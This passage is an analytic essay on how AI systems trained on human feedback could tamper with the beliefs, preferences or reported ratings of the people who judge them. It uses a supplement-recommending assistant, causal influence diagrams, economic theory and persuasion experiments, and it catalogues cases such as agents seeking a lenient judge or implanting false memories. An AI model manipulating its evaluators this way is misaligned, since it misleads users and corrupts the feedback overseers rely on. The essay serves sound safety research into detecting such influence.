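# Why belief, preference and feedback tampering are hard to separate in practice

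## Three ways an AI system can influence the person who judges it

Many AI systems learn from human judgement. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. For some tasks, a programmer can write a rule that computes the reward, such as the score of a game. Nobody can write such a rule for most of what people want from an assistant, so developers ask people instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit large language models to people's preferences, people compare or rate a model's answers, and their judgements become the reward. Recommender systems on social platforms learn from clicks, likes and watch time in much the same way.

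Developers want an AI system that serves people well, and they use people's stated approval as a stand-in because they can measure it. A person's verdict depends on how good the answer was, but also on what the person believes, what they want, and how they turn a private judgement into a thumbs-up. The system's output can shift any of the last three, because the person reads the answer before judging it. A system can therefore earn more approval either by giving better answers or by changing the person who judges them.

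Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward gaming, where an agent exploits a mistake in the reward's specification, from reward tampering, where it changes the process that computes the reward. One agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in a small circle, collecting points and crashing into other boats. This was gaming because the agent didn't change the scoring code. When the reward comes from a human verdict, the process that computes it includes the person's thinking, so tampering with it means changing something about that person.

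### Beliefs, preferences and reports

Belief tampering is unintended influence on what a person thinks is true, as a means to more reward. Preference tampering is the same kind of influence on what a person wants.

"Feedback tampering" has a broad and a narrow sense, and much confusion comes from switching between them. In the broad sense, it is any unintended influence on the feedback that trains or rewards the system, including influence through the person's beliefs or preferences. Belief tampering and preference tampering are then types of feedback tampering, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three has occurred. In the narrow sense, feedback tampering is unintended influence on the reported evaluation alone, while the person's beliefs and preferences stay the same. The three are then alternatives, and one can ask which has occurred. The term has this narrow sense below unless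 otherwise noted.

These definitions depend partly on the word "unintended", which means unintended by the designers. A useful system will often lead people to change their minds for good reasons. Hofstätter, in the post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, imagines a cooking AI that proposes an exotic recipe. The person doubts it, tastes the dish and ends up loving it. Nobody would want to train that away. But if the same system finds that it can easily talk the person into ordering toast, it can increase its reward without ever having to bake a cake again. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such a system is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless without one. They also concede that any line between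 harmful, neutral and beneficial influence rests on a value judgement, so anyone who calls an influence "tampering" has already made that judgement.

To count as tampering, the influence must also work "as a means to more reward". This requires a causal path from the system's action, through some state of the person, to the system's reward. If an assistant's tone leaves its users gloomier but doesn't change how they rate it, the gloom is a side effect rather than tampering, though it may well be a serious harm.

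### A supplement, and three routes to the same approval

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. An assistant recommends a food supplement to a user. Let v be the value that the user places on the promised benefit, p the chance, in the user's opinion, that the supplement works, and c the burden of the cost. The user's net value from buying is then

v·p − c

The user does not calculate perfectly, so a higher net value makes buying more likely but not certain. The user buys with probability σ(v·p − c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. This function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%, large positive numbers giving close to 100%, and large negative numbers giving close to 0%.

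The assistant is rewarded when the user gives a thumbs-up, which happens with probability σ(v·p − c + b). The term b is the reporting bias, the gap between the evaluation a person gives and the one their beliefs and preferences would produce. When b = 0, the rating depends on the same judgement as the purchase. A positive b might come from politeness, or from a request for five stars at the end of the chat.

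In the starting case, v = 10, p = 0.3, c = 4 and b = 0, and the evidence also supports a p of 0.3. The net value is 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 27%. The cases below change one quantity at a time.

| What changes | v | p | c | b | v·p − c + b | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| The belief that it works | 10 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
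| The value of the benefit | 20 | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| The reporting bias | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 88% |

The assistant might overstate the evidence until the user thinks success is twice as likely. It might emphasize the benefits of having more energy until the user cares twice as much about having it. Or it might persuade the user to give a higher rating without changing that belief or preference. In all three cases, a developer who looks only at the thumbs-up rate sees the same rise, from 27% to 88%.

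Other combinations of changes can also produce the 88% approval rate. Approval depends on the four quantities only through the sum v·p − c + b, so any values that bring this sum to 2 give the same rate. For example, a user with p = 0.4, v = 12 and b = 1.2 has changed a little in every respect and also approves 88% of the time. One observed rate gives one equation with several unknowns. More data of the same kind will make the estimate of 88% more precise but won't identify its cause, so tests that separate these cases need a different kind of observation.

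### Diagrams of incentives

Researchers can ask which routes a system's training could reward before they ask which route the system used. The standard tool for this is the causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives precise definitions and proofs for it.

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three types of node. A decision node, usually a square, represents what the agent chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, represents what the agent maximises, such as reward. Round nodes, called structure nodes or chance nodes depending on the paper, represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a round node or a utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it decides, and Everitt and Hutter draw these arrows dotted to distinguish them. The arrows cannot form a cycle.

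Everitt and colleagues use the example of a content recommender that chooses which posts to show and whose utility is clicks. The round nodes in their diagram include the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after reading, labelled "influenced user opinions". A path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks. The designers want posts that fit the user's interests. They do not want the system to make users more polarised so that their clicks become easier to predict, but the path means that the system could increase clicks by doing this.

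The formal notion is the instrumental control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. Take an agent that already behaves optimally. Pick a variable X, and imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still responds to the decision that the agent in fact made. If the expected utility changes, and this holds for every optimal way of behaving, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols,

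E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

where U is the utility, pa is the information that the agent has when it decides, and U_{X_d} is the utility with only X switched to its value under d.

In the supplement example, suppose the assistant can send either a plain message, which leaves p at 0.3, or a glowing one, which raises p to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The glowing message gets 88% approval and the plain one gets 27%, so the optimal assistant sends the glowing one. If the glowing message left p at 0.3, as the plain one does, its approval would drop to 27%. The assistant's reward therefore depends on its control over the user's belief, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on p.

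That calculation needed numbers that nobody has for real users. The diagrams are useful because they support a criterion that needs only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender example, the user's original opinions don't meet this criterion. They affect clicks, so a recommender that could set them would benefit, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts. The influenced opinions do meet it, because the choice of posts affects them and they affect clicks.

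The word "admits" means that at least one set of numbers compatible with the arrows produces the incentive. If no path runs through X, then either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so switching X to its value under another decision makes no difference. If a path does run through X, the proof constructs a case in which the incentive arises. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, as long as the diagram is right, but the presence of a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

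If v is zero in the supplement example, the user does not care about the benefit. The general diagram still has a path from the message through p to the thumbs-up, but p is multiplied by zero, so the assistant gains nothing by inflating it. Everitt and Hutter, in a 2021 revision written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, mention a similar exception in which an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, whatever the arrows look like. A path therefore shows that there may be an incentive, not that there is one. Writers do not always keep to this distinction. Hofstätter's later post, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, introduces the criterion by stating that where there is such a path there is an incentive, though the analysis that follows mostly uses "may". The theorem does not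 support the stronger claim, so citing a diagram does not prove that a system has a motive to manipulate.

If the diagram of the supplement case has arrows from the assistant's message to p, v and b, and from each of these to the thumbs-up, the criterion gives the same result for all three routes, so it cannot identify which one the system took. It cannot rank them either, because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the arrows don't show the relative strength of incentives. They add that an analyst has to know the causal relations beforehand, and that these often follow from how designers built the agent and its objective. That helps with the part of the diagram that describes reward code, but much less with the part that describes a person's mind, where even the choice of variables is open to dispute.

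An agent can also have an incentive to influence a person without having an incentive to control them. An assistant that asks "What do you want the supplement for?" influences what the user types next, and may earn more reward as a result. Everitt and Hutter distinguish the two incentives by the causal paths from the user's reply to the reward. If every path passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent has reason only to make the reply more informative. They use the term "tampering incentive" only for paths that reach the reward without passing through a later action. A question that also made the user worry about tiredness would have both kinds of path.

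A trained system may not act on an incentive that its training contains. Carroll and colleagues list ordinary reasons for this: too little data or training, too little capacity, or a learning process that settled on some other strategy. The time over which a system optimises also matters. A recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. Influence can also appear without such an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative phrasing from the internet text it learned to imitate. Examining the objective alone would not reveal this kind of influence, so Carroll and colleagues recommend examining the whole training setup.

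### The same words in different papers

The terms have moved around, and a reader who goes from one paper to the next can easily misread a result.

In 2019 Everitt and Hutter divided reward tampering by what the agent changes: the reward function itself, the feedback that trains it, or the input to it. They define feedback tampering very broadly, to include preventing the user from giving feedback at all and manipulating the user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without serving the user. In one of their examples, an agent in a small grid world should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. It can learn what to value from an expert or from a fool who approves of both. An agent that seeks out the fool has tampered with its feedback in this broad sense, but it has done so by choosing its judge, without changing anyone's beliefs, wants or reporting habits. This fits none of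 the three routes through a single person.

The 2021 revision instead separates the intended reward function, which the designers want the agent to optimise, from the implemented reward function, which provides the actual reward and may change as users correct it. It treats feedback tampering as one way of influencing how the implemented function is trained or updated, and no longer gives it a separate chapter. Both versions focus on the mechanism that produces reward, and neither addresses whether bad feedback came from a false belief or a new desire.

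"Belief tampering" is the more misleading term, because in the 2019 version it refers to the agent's own beliefs. An agent might alter its memory or its picture of the world to make itself believe it is getting more reward, like a person who plugs into a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. Everitt and Hutter conclude that none of the agents in their paper has an incentive to do this, because each one chooses its actions using its current beliefs about the future, not the beliefs it would later hold. Their conclusion is no reassurance that an agent would leave human beliefs alone.

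Hofstätter uses the term for unintended changes to the beliefs of the humans who take part in training, and concludes, much more pessimistically, that most of the designs that remove the incentive for reward tampering may still leave one for belief tampering. The two results are compatible. The 2021 version of the earlier paper assumes a fixed intended reward function, so an agent can corrupt the record of what people want but cannot change what they want. Hofstätter lets the intended function change at each step, depending on the agent's last action and the state of the world. In the post's example, an AI runs a company for shareholders who care only about profit. If they learned that the company was contributing to global warming, they would also want lower emissions. An AI with an incentive to keep its present goal might give them false emissions data or try to convince them that global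 warming is not real.

Hofstätter's model also equates the human's beliefs with the intended reward function, so one node represents both what the shareholders think is true and what they want the company to do. This is adequate for the post's purpose, which is to find out whether any path runs through the human. But "belief tampering" in that post therefore includes preference tampering, and readers can't use its diagrams to tell the two apart.

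Researchers keep introducing new terms. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe a language model influencing the preference data that developers then train it on, which is close to the broad sense of feedback tampering.

### Why the label matters

How approval reaches 88% matters partly because the two routes cause different harm. With p raised to 0.6, the user buys the supplement 88% of the time because of a false belief. With b raised to 3, the chance of a purchase is still 27%, so the user loses almost nothing. The harm is instead to the training data, from which the assistant learns that its advice was good.

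The label also determines what to check and what to repair. If the assistant inflated a belief, accurate evidence about the supplement should bring approval back down, and a sensible safeguard is to check factual claims before they reach the user. That check doesn't help against a doubled v, because the user's beliefs are already accurate and an assistant can double someone's desire for more energy without saying anything false. An investigator would have to ask how the desire arose and whether the user endorses it, and developers might turn to a training objective that gives the system no credit for effects that pass through preferences. If only the report changed, investigators would compare what users say with what they do, and developers would change how they collect ratings. A team that guesses wrong can install a working safeguard against a kind of influence the system never used, and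 approval will stay at 88%.

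## Deciding whether a changed want is a changed belief

When the assistant in the supplement example persuades the user to raise p from 0.3 to 0.6, the user's net value, v·p − c, rises from −1 to 2, so they now want a supplement they did not want before. They want it because they now think it is more likely to give them more energy. The new want looks like preference tampering, but v is still 10, so the user values having more energy exactly as much as before.

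The usual approach is to distinguish fundamental from derived preferences. A fundamental preference is for something a person wants for its own sake, such as being healthy. A derived, or instrumental, preference is for something a person wants because of what they believe it leads to. The user's want for the supplement is derived, so it changes whenever the belief behind it changes. If every such change counted as preference tampering, most belief tampering would count too, because false beliefs about a product usually raise its rating by making people want it. It is more useful to call a case belief tampering when a changed belief explains the changed want, and to reserve "preference tampering" for any change in what the person wants that the changed belief doesn't explain.

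### Tracing a want back to a belief

The first step in the check is to name the want as narrowly as possible, such as this user wanting to buy this supplement. The second is to ask what they want it for, which here is more energy. The third is to hold fixed their belief about how likely the supplement is to give them more energy, either by asking them to suppose that the chance is still 0.3 or by showing them evidence that brings their estimate back to 0.3. The last is to see whether they still want to buy it.

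If the assistant changed only p, returning p to 0.3 brings the net value back to −1 and the chance of a purchase back to 27%. If it doubled v instead, the net value at p = 0.3 is 2, and the user still buys 88% of the time. A user with v = 12 and p = 0.4 falls between these cases. Their net value is 0.8, which gives a 69% chance of a purchase. Returning p to 0.3 lowers the net value to −0.4 and the chance to 40%, so only part of the new want remains.

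Which value to hold the belief at depends on the question. To find out how the want arose, an investigator should use what the person believed before the assistant intervened. To find out whether the want rests on a mistake, they should use what the evidence supports. Both values are 0.3 here, but they can differ. If an overly sceptical user starts at 0.1 and the assistant brings them to 0.3, the new want is explained by a changed belief that is now correct.

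The check may also need repeating. Suppose v has doubled from 10 to 20, and the user says they want more energy to get promoted. If the promotion is worth 25 to them and they think more energy would secure it with probability q, then v = 25·q, and v doubles if the assistant persuades them that q is 0.8 rather than 0.4. The apparently stronger desire for energy then comes from a change in a second belief, about whether energy leads to promotion. An investigator has to keep asking why the person wants each thing until they have no further answer. Many people cannot trace their own reasons very far, so even the last answer may not be a fundamental preference.

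### Stable tastes or changing preferences

Economists have long disagreed about how far to pursue these questions. Stigler and Becker (1977) took an extreme position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposing that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people, so economists should look elsewhere for the cause of any change in behaviour. Economists had usually stopped looking once an explanation came down to a difference in tastes, treating the Latin maxim in the title, "there is no disputing about tastes", as permission to do so.

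In their model, people want things such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. Stigler and Becker call these "commodities", and each household produces them for itself from purchases, time, skill and knowledge. In their account of advertising, a simplified version of the production rule is

Z = g(A)·x

where Z is the amount of the commodity, x is the quantity of the product, A is the advertising that reaches the household, and g is how much of the commodity the household thinks it gets from each unit. The implicit price of the commodity is the product's price divided by g. Advertising that raises g lowers this implicit price, so the household may buy more of the product without any change in its tastes. The household's belief can be true or false.

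The supplement example fits this model well. The user is more likely than not to buy when v is greater than c/p. By overstating the evidence, the assistant lowers c/p from 13.3 to 6.7, which takes it below the user's v of 10. Stigler and Becker would call this a fall in the perceived price of energy, with no change in taste.

Stigler and Becker would resist the idea that v itself could double, and would look instead for a hidden belief such as q, or for a skill. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it becomes. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill, so each hour yields more appreciation. A skill is not a belief, so even someone who accepts that tastes are stable needs a category for changes that no fact-check would reverse. Stigler and Becker treat heroin in the same way. Past use means that more heroin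 is needed for the same euphoria, and users whose demand for euphoria falls little in response take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. On this account, a recommender that got its users addicted would leave their tastes unchanged, even though it harmed them.

Stigler and Becker describe their thesis that tastes are stable as an assertion about the world that cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by the explanations it yields. An investigator who adopts the thesis has chosen how to describe cases, but still has no evidence that a particular assistant did not alter its user's desires.

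Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, let preferences change with the reasons that motivate a person. In their model, a person comparing options attends to only some of their properties, the "motivationally salient" ones. The person also has a "weighing relation", a ranking of combinations of properties that stays fixed when attention shifts. In their example, a person choosing among cakes ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. When both properties are salient, the person prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness is salient, that preference reverses, although the person has learned nothing new about either cake.

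An assistant that keeps steering the conversation back to tiredness could work in the same way, without making any claim about the supplement. A user who used to judge supplements mainly by cost now judges them by the energy they are supposed to give, so v goes up. Dietrich and List would call this a change of preference. They describe a rise in p as the classical case, in which new information about likely outcomes changes a derived preference.

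Dietrich and List also explain why they would not treat every change of preference as learning. A rational learner reverses a preference only when new information changes the probabilities, according to Bayes' rule, of outcomes they already considered possible. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, so it cannot easily explain a person who switches back and forth between preferences as the setting changes. A pure learner also would not guard against their own future preferences, yet Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that being inside would make the attractions of wine salient and reverse his preference. A changed belief is therefore probably not the whole explanation if the user's want appeared without any new information, comes and goes with the setting, or is one the user had tried to avoid acquiring.

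Dietrich and List concede that their model can be read in a second way. The weighing relation could count as a fixed, deeper preference over options as the person perceives them. Salience would then change the perception but not the deeper preference. They think the choice between the two readings is partly subjective and that settling it may require psychology.

The two theories agree about a raised p but can disagree about a doubled v. The user's purchases can't settle the disagreement, because preferences determine choice only together with expectations, as Rosenberg (2009) notes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*. The wording of the assistant's messages may not settle it either. Stigler and Becker point out that a plain and accurate statement, such as the offer of a genuine dollar bill for ten cents, can be highly persuasive. Anyone who reports that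 an assistant changed a user's preferences should therefore say what they count as a preference.

### Tastes that the person has not tried

The check relies on people knowing what they like. A user who has never felt the promised energy can only guess how much they would value it. If the assistant tells them they will love the feeling, their guess may rise from 10 to 20, which raises the net value to 2, just as a stronger desire would. But the guess is a belief about their own taste. When the user supposes they would enjoy the effect only half as much, the want disappears, so the check classifies the case as belief tampering, though an onlooker would probably say the assistant had aroused a desire.

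Trying the product sometimes helps show whether a belief or a preference changed. If the user takes the supplement for a month, gets the promised energy and values it at 10, the assistant had inflated a belief. If the user values it at 20, the result is ambiguous, because the month may have revealed a taste the user already had or created a new one. Stigler and Becker would describe a taste that grows with exposure as an acquired skill. Dietrich and List, in *A model of non-informational preference change*, treat experience as a source of preference change distinct from learning information.

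Timing is weak evidence of whether someone discovered an existing preference or acquired a new one. A liking that is fully present at the first try looks like a discovery, while one that grows over many tries looks acquired, but some people need many tries to find out what they like. The assistant's promise may also affect the experience. When the cooking AI wins someone over to an exotic recipe, the diner's delight doesn't show whether the dish revealed a preference or formed one.

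### Beliefs that something is good or shameful

Suppose the assistant persuades the user that being tired at work is shameful. The user can state this view, doubt it and argue for it, as with any other belief. But in accepting it, they also come to want not to be tired. The third step of the check is then hard to complete, because it is unclear how to hold the belief fixed while letting the want vary.

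The same problem arises for the weighing relation. Dietrich and List allow a thin interpretation, in which the relation is only a disposition to prefer some combinations of properties to others, and a richer one, in which it represents the person's judgements about which combinations are better. They treat the relation as stable, but if an assistant altered it, the change would count as a changed want on the thin interpretation and a changed judgement on the richer one. The person's behaviour would be the same in both cases.

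David Hume, whom Dietrich and List quote, separated judgement from desire. He held that a desire is unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it, and that even then the judgement is at fault. Someone who follows Hume could divide "being tired at work is shameful" into a factual claim, perhaps that colleagues think less of tired people, and an attitude towards being tired. Ordinary experience gives this division some support, since people can think a third drink shameful and still want it. An investigator can check the factual claim in the usual way, but no evidence about colleagues would confirm or refute the attitude, and it remains unclear whether to call it a belief or a want. The investigator can be open about this by recording it as an evaluative belief and stating how it was counted, or by using a single variable for the person's whole cognitive state and giving up the distinction.

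### Wants that outlast a correction

A want can survive the belief that produced it. For example, the user might start buying the supplement at p = 0.6, later learn the truth and sincerely return to p = 0.3, but still want it. This is still belief tampering, because the label depends on how the want arose, and the assistant produced it entirely by changing a belief. An investigator who runs the check now may wrongly conclude that the assistant changed a preference, because the want remains after the belief has returned to 0.3. The case does need a different remedy, because accurate evidence no longer removes the want.

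A purchase that continues after a correction doesn't have to reflect a new taste. Stigler and Becker explain habits by the cost of making decisions. In their example, a buyer looks for the best price only occasionally and otherwise stays with the same supplier. Let C be the cost of a search, P the price just after a search, and δ the fraction by which the price rises with each later purchase. The cheapest plan is to search again after about

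r = √(2C / δP)

purchases. With C = 2, P = 4 and δ = 0.01, r is 10. A user who reconsiders a supplement in a similar way might buy several more bottles after a correction without valuing energy any more than before.

Another possibility is that the correction only partly worked. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was small (r = −0.05) and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Corrections were less effective when people had already encountered the misinformation several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Both conditions could easily hold for someone who has talked to the same assistant for months.

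*Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), part of a dispute over another meta-analysis, raises the question of whether to average changes in beliefs with changes in behaviour. Such an average may be reasonable for judging corrections in general, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs persisted or the wants did. Finding out whether wants outlive beliefs requires measuring each separately.

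Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, measured beliefs about crime and views of Donald Trump separately during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Their first experiment used two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people. A control group read an article about birdwatching, and the other participants read a news article in which Trump suggested that crime was rising dramatically. Some versions of the news article included a fact-check with FBI figures showing a long decline, and some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman disputing the figures. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how crime had changed and how favourably they viewed Trump.

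Among Trump's supporters, adding the fact-check alone lowered the belief that crime had risen by 0.86 points in one sample and 0.97 in the other. Their favourability towards Trump fell by 0.10 and 0.21 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. The second experiment, run on the night of the first presidential debate, tested a correction to Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. The correction moved his supporters' beliefs about unemployment by 0.54 points in the accurate direction, but five days later it had no detectable effect on their favourability towards him or on their votes.

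Nothing in the experiments indicates that the false beliefs had produced the support, so these results need not be examples of wants outlasting the beliefs behind them. Participants stated which candidate they supported before they read anything. In the sample of 1,203, Trump's supporters gave the same average rating for crime, 4.17 out of 5, whether they had read his uncorrected claim or the birdwatching article. Support for a candidate also depends on many considerations. If it is a sum such as v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … with dozens of terms, lowering one p barely changes the total, even if every term depends on a belief.

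The data are also compatible with a modest effect of nearly half a point, because the estimated drop of 0.21 has a margin of error of about 0.25 in either direction. Nyhan and colleagues say effects might be larger for less well-known candidates, or if fact-checkers corrected a series of claims. If a want persists after one belief is corrected, an investigator can conclude only that the want didn't depend entirely on that belief.

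### Factual claims and changes of opinion

People's opinions moved considerably when language models gave them one claim after another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of political opinion on a percentage scale before and after a conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

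The researchers randomly varied which strategy they told the models to use. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

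These percentages describe how closely the size of the effect follows the number of claims across conditions, so they do not mean that 44% of the opinion change worked through beliefs. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, and a conversation with more claims may also have seemed more confident or thorough. Showing that the change worked through beliefs would also require knowing which claims participants came to accept. Even the outcome is hard to classify, because agreeing that a government ought to adopt a policy is itself an evaluative belief. Hackenburg and colleagues call what they measured an attitude in some places and refer to "belief change" in others, so their wording doesn't settle which it was.

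One part of the study resembles an AI system that earns reward by changing people. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points. It also added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The increase in claims is what one would expect if opinions follow beliefs, though it doesn't prove that they do.

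False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not persuade people significantly more. An investigator who finds false statements in a transcript still has to show that those statements changed the user's mind.

A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained. The opinion scores alone can't show whether they still believed the claims or had forgotten them and kept the opinion.

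### When wants change beliefs

Wants can also influence beliefs. Psychologists use the term directional motivation when people process information in a way that favours a conclusion they prefer. Suppose the assistant doubles v to 20 by dwelling on tiredness. The user, now keen on a remedy, may look for favourable reviews and give them too much credit, raising p from 0.3 to 0.45. The net value is then 20 × 0.45 − 4 = 5. An investigator who finds this inflated p might conclude that the assistant misrepresented the evidence, even though it never mentioned the evidence. Correcting p to 0.3 lowers the net value only to 2, and the same want may raise p again.

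The crime experiment offers some evidence of this kind of influence. Trump's supporters rated the article as less accurate when it included the fact-check, by 0.17 and 0.21 points on a four-point scale in the two samples. Clinton's supporters rated it as more accurate, by 0.40 and 0.65 points. In the smaller sample, the fact-check also led Trump's supporters to rate federal crime statistics as less accurate. Yet their own estimates of crime moved towards those statistics. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning can coexist with belief updating. In this experiment, motivated reasoning seems to have affected how people judged the article and its sources more than what they believed about crime.

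The researchers decided which article each participant saw, so these findings concern what people accept, not what they choose to read. The researchers did not assign people to support a candidate, so the two groups may already have differed in how much they trusted journalists or the FBI. Someone who already distrusts a source has a reason to discount it, so the apparent effect of a want on a belief could instead be the effect of another belief.

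The order in which the belief and the want changed is the best guide to which caused the other. If p jumped when the assistant made a claim and the user's interest followed, the want probably came from the belief. If the user first became preoccupied with tiredness and p rose over the next few weeks of reading, the want probably changed the belief. A single questionnaire after the purchase cannot show that order, because by then both v and p are high.

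## Reading a change in feedback

Training data records ratings, but rarely what a person believes or wants. In the supplement example, the same rise in approval could come from a changed belief (p), a changed preference (v) or a changed reporting bias (b). An investigator can look for other evidence, but a training algorithm must convert the rating into a reward immediately, which requires an assumption about people.

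### How reward learning interprets a choice

The standard assumption is Boltzmann rationality. People choose with some randomness, but the more one option is worth than another, the more reliably they pick it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the usual version as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·(G(A) − G(B)))

where G is the value to the person of everything the system did, σ is the logistic function from the supplement example, and β is a positive number for how consistently the person chooses. With β near zero the choice is close to a coin toss, and with a large β the better option nearly always wins. The formula contains the value of what actually happened. It has no term for what the person thinks happened, and none for a gap between their judgement and their report.

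Developers use the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. Given enough comparisons, this recovers G up to a constant, as Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 for people who see everything. Adding the same constant to every outcome's value doesn't change which outcome is best.

In the supplement example, if a thumbs-up is modeled as choosing the recommendation over an alternative worth zero, with β set to 1, an approval rate of 88% implies a value of 2. If the assistant inflated p or raised b, the purchase is actually worth −1 to the user, so the learned value is too high by 3. If it doubled v, the learned value matches the user's new preferences but not their old ones. In all three cases, the algorithm records 2 as the user's preference.

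Comparing answers removes a reporting bias that affects every score equally. If a polite user adds 3 to every score, subtracting one score from another cancels the 3. A bias that favours some answers over others remains after the subtraction, so if the user gives flattering answers extra points, the system learns to flatter.

Lang and colleagues, citing a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong, note that an algorithm can't learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to come from outside the ratings, so a better algorithm alone can't estimate the user's beliefs and biases alongside their preferences.

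### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter's grid world, where an agent can take instructions from an expert or a fool, shows the same problem without randomness in the feedback. In their simplified numerical version, the user wants diamonds, and the agent starts with accurate feedback from the expert, "diamond". It has two actions left. An attempt to gather a diamond succeeds 25% of the time, while an attempt to gather a rock always succeeds. Asking the fool takes one action and always produces the feedback "rock". The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it gathers the object named in the latest feedback.

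If the agent spends both actions looking for diamonds, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool and then gathers a rock, its reward is 0 + 1 = 1. A standard agent therefore asks the fool, and the user gets a rock they didn't want.

The mistake is to treat "rock" as evidence about the user. The fool is equally likely to give that answer whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, so by Bayes' rule it carries no information. An algorithm given those two probabilities would ignore the fool. Everitt and Hutter point out that the algorithm could not learn them from its own data, because the data never includes the user's real preferences. Designers have to supply the probabilities and can get them wrong. If they gave the fool and the expert equal credibility, the agent might ask both and average the answers.

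### Sorting the other cases

Everitt and Hutter give seven more cases of feedback tampering, a term they use broadly. Unlike the grid world, most of these involve changing a person.

| Case | What changes | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| A city's AI submits approving feedback to itself through the residents' web interface | The data only | None of the three |
| A robot bangs its head against a wall to press the feedback button on it | The data only | None of the three |
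| A robot asks a suggestive question, promising luxury in the afterlife to people who choose rocks | A belief, or only the answer | Belief or narrow feedback tampering |
| A social network erodes its users' intellectual integrity until they like what it serves | Tastes or standards | Preference tampering |
| An agent supplies a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything | Mood | Depends on what the mood affects |
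| An agent plants news stories about "great" ways to train a reward model | A belief about how to give feedback | Belief tampering |
| An AI implants false memories of a good deed that nobody has rewarded yet | A belief about the past | Belief tampering |

The suggestive question could work in two ways. One user believes the promise and now wants rocks as a means to a comfortable afterlife, a derived preference that rests on a false belief. Another finds the promise absurd but answers "rocks" because the wording makes any other answer awkward. The robot receives the same data point from both users, but only the second user's answer results from narrow feedback tampering.

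The drug is harder to classify. If it makes people score more generously without changing their beliefs or preferences, it has raised b, and the narrow label fits. But a euphoric user may also come to believe that the work went well, or stop caring about things that used to matter to them, which is a change in preference. A single dose could easily have all three effects. Mood is one reason some researchers prefer a single variable for a person's whole cognitive state.

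A false belief can raise b, as with the planted news stories. A reader of those stories may come to believe that the right way to train an assistant is to reward it for confidence. They judge the assistant's work as accurately as before and want the same things from it, so only b would change in the supplement formula. But the cause is a false belief about how to give feedback, and telling them the truth might fix it.

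Everitt and Hutter mark only the social network example as possibly real. Even in that example, "intellectual integrity" could mean a taste for good arguments or the skill to recognise them, and Stigler and Becker would probably call the loss of either a loss of skill. None of the seven cases is clearly narrow feedback tampering.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

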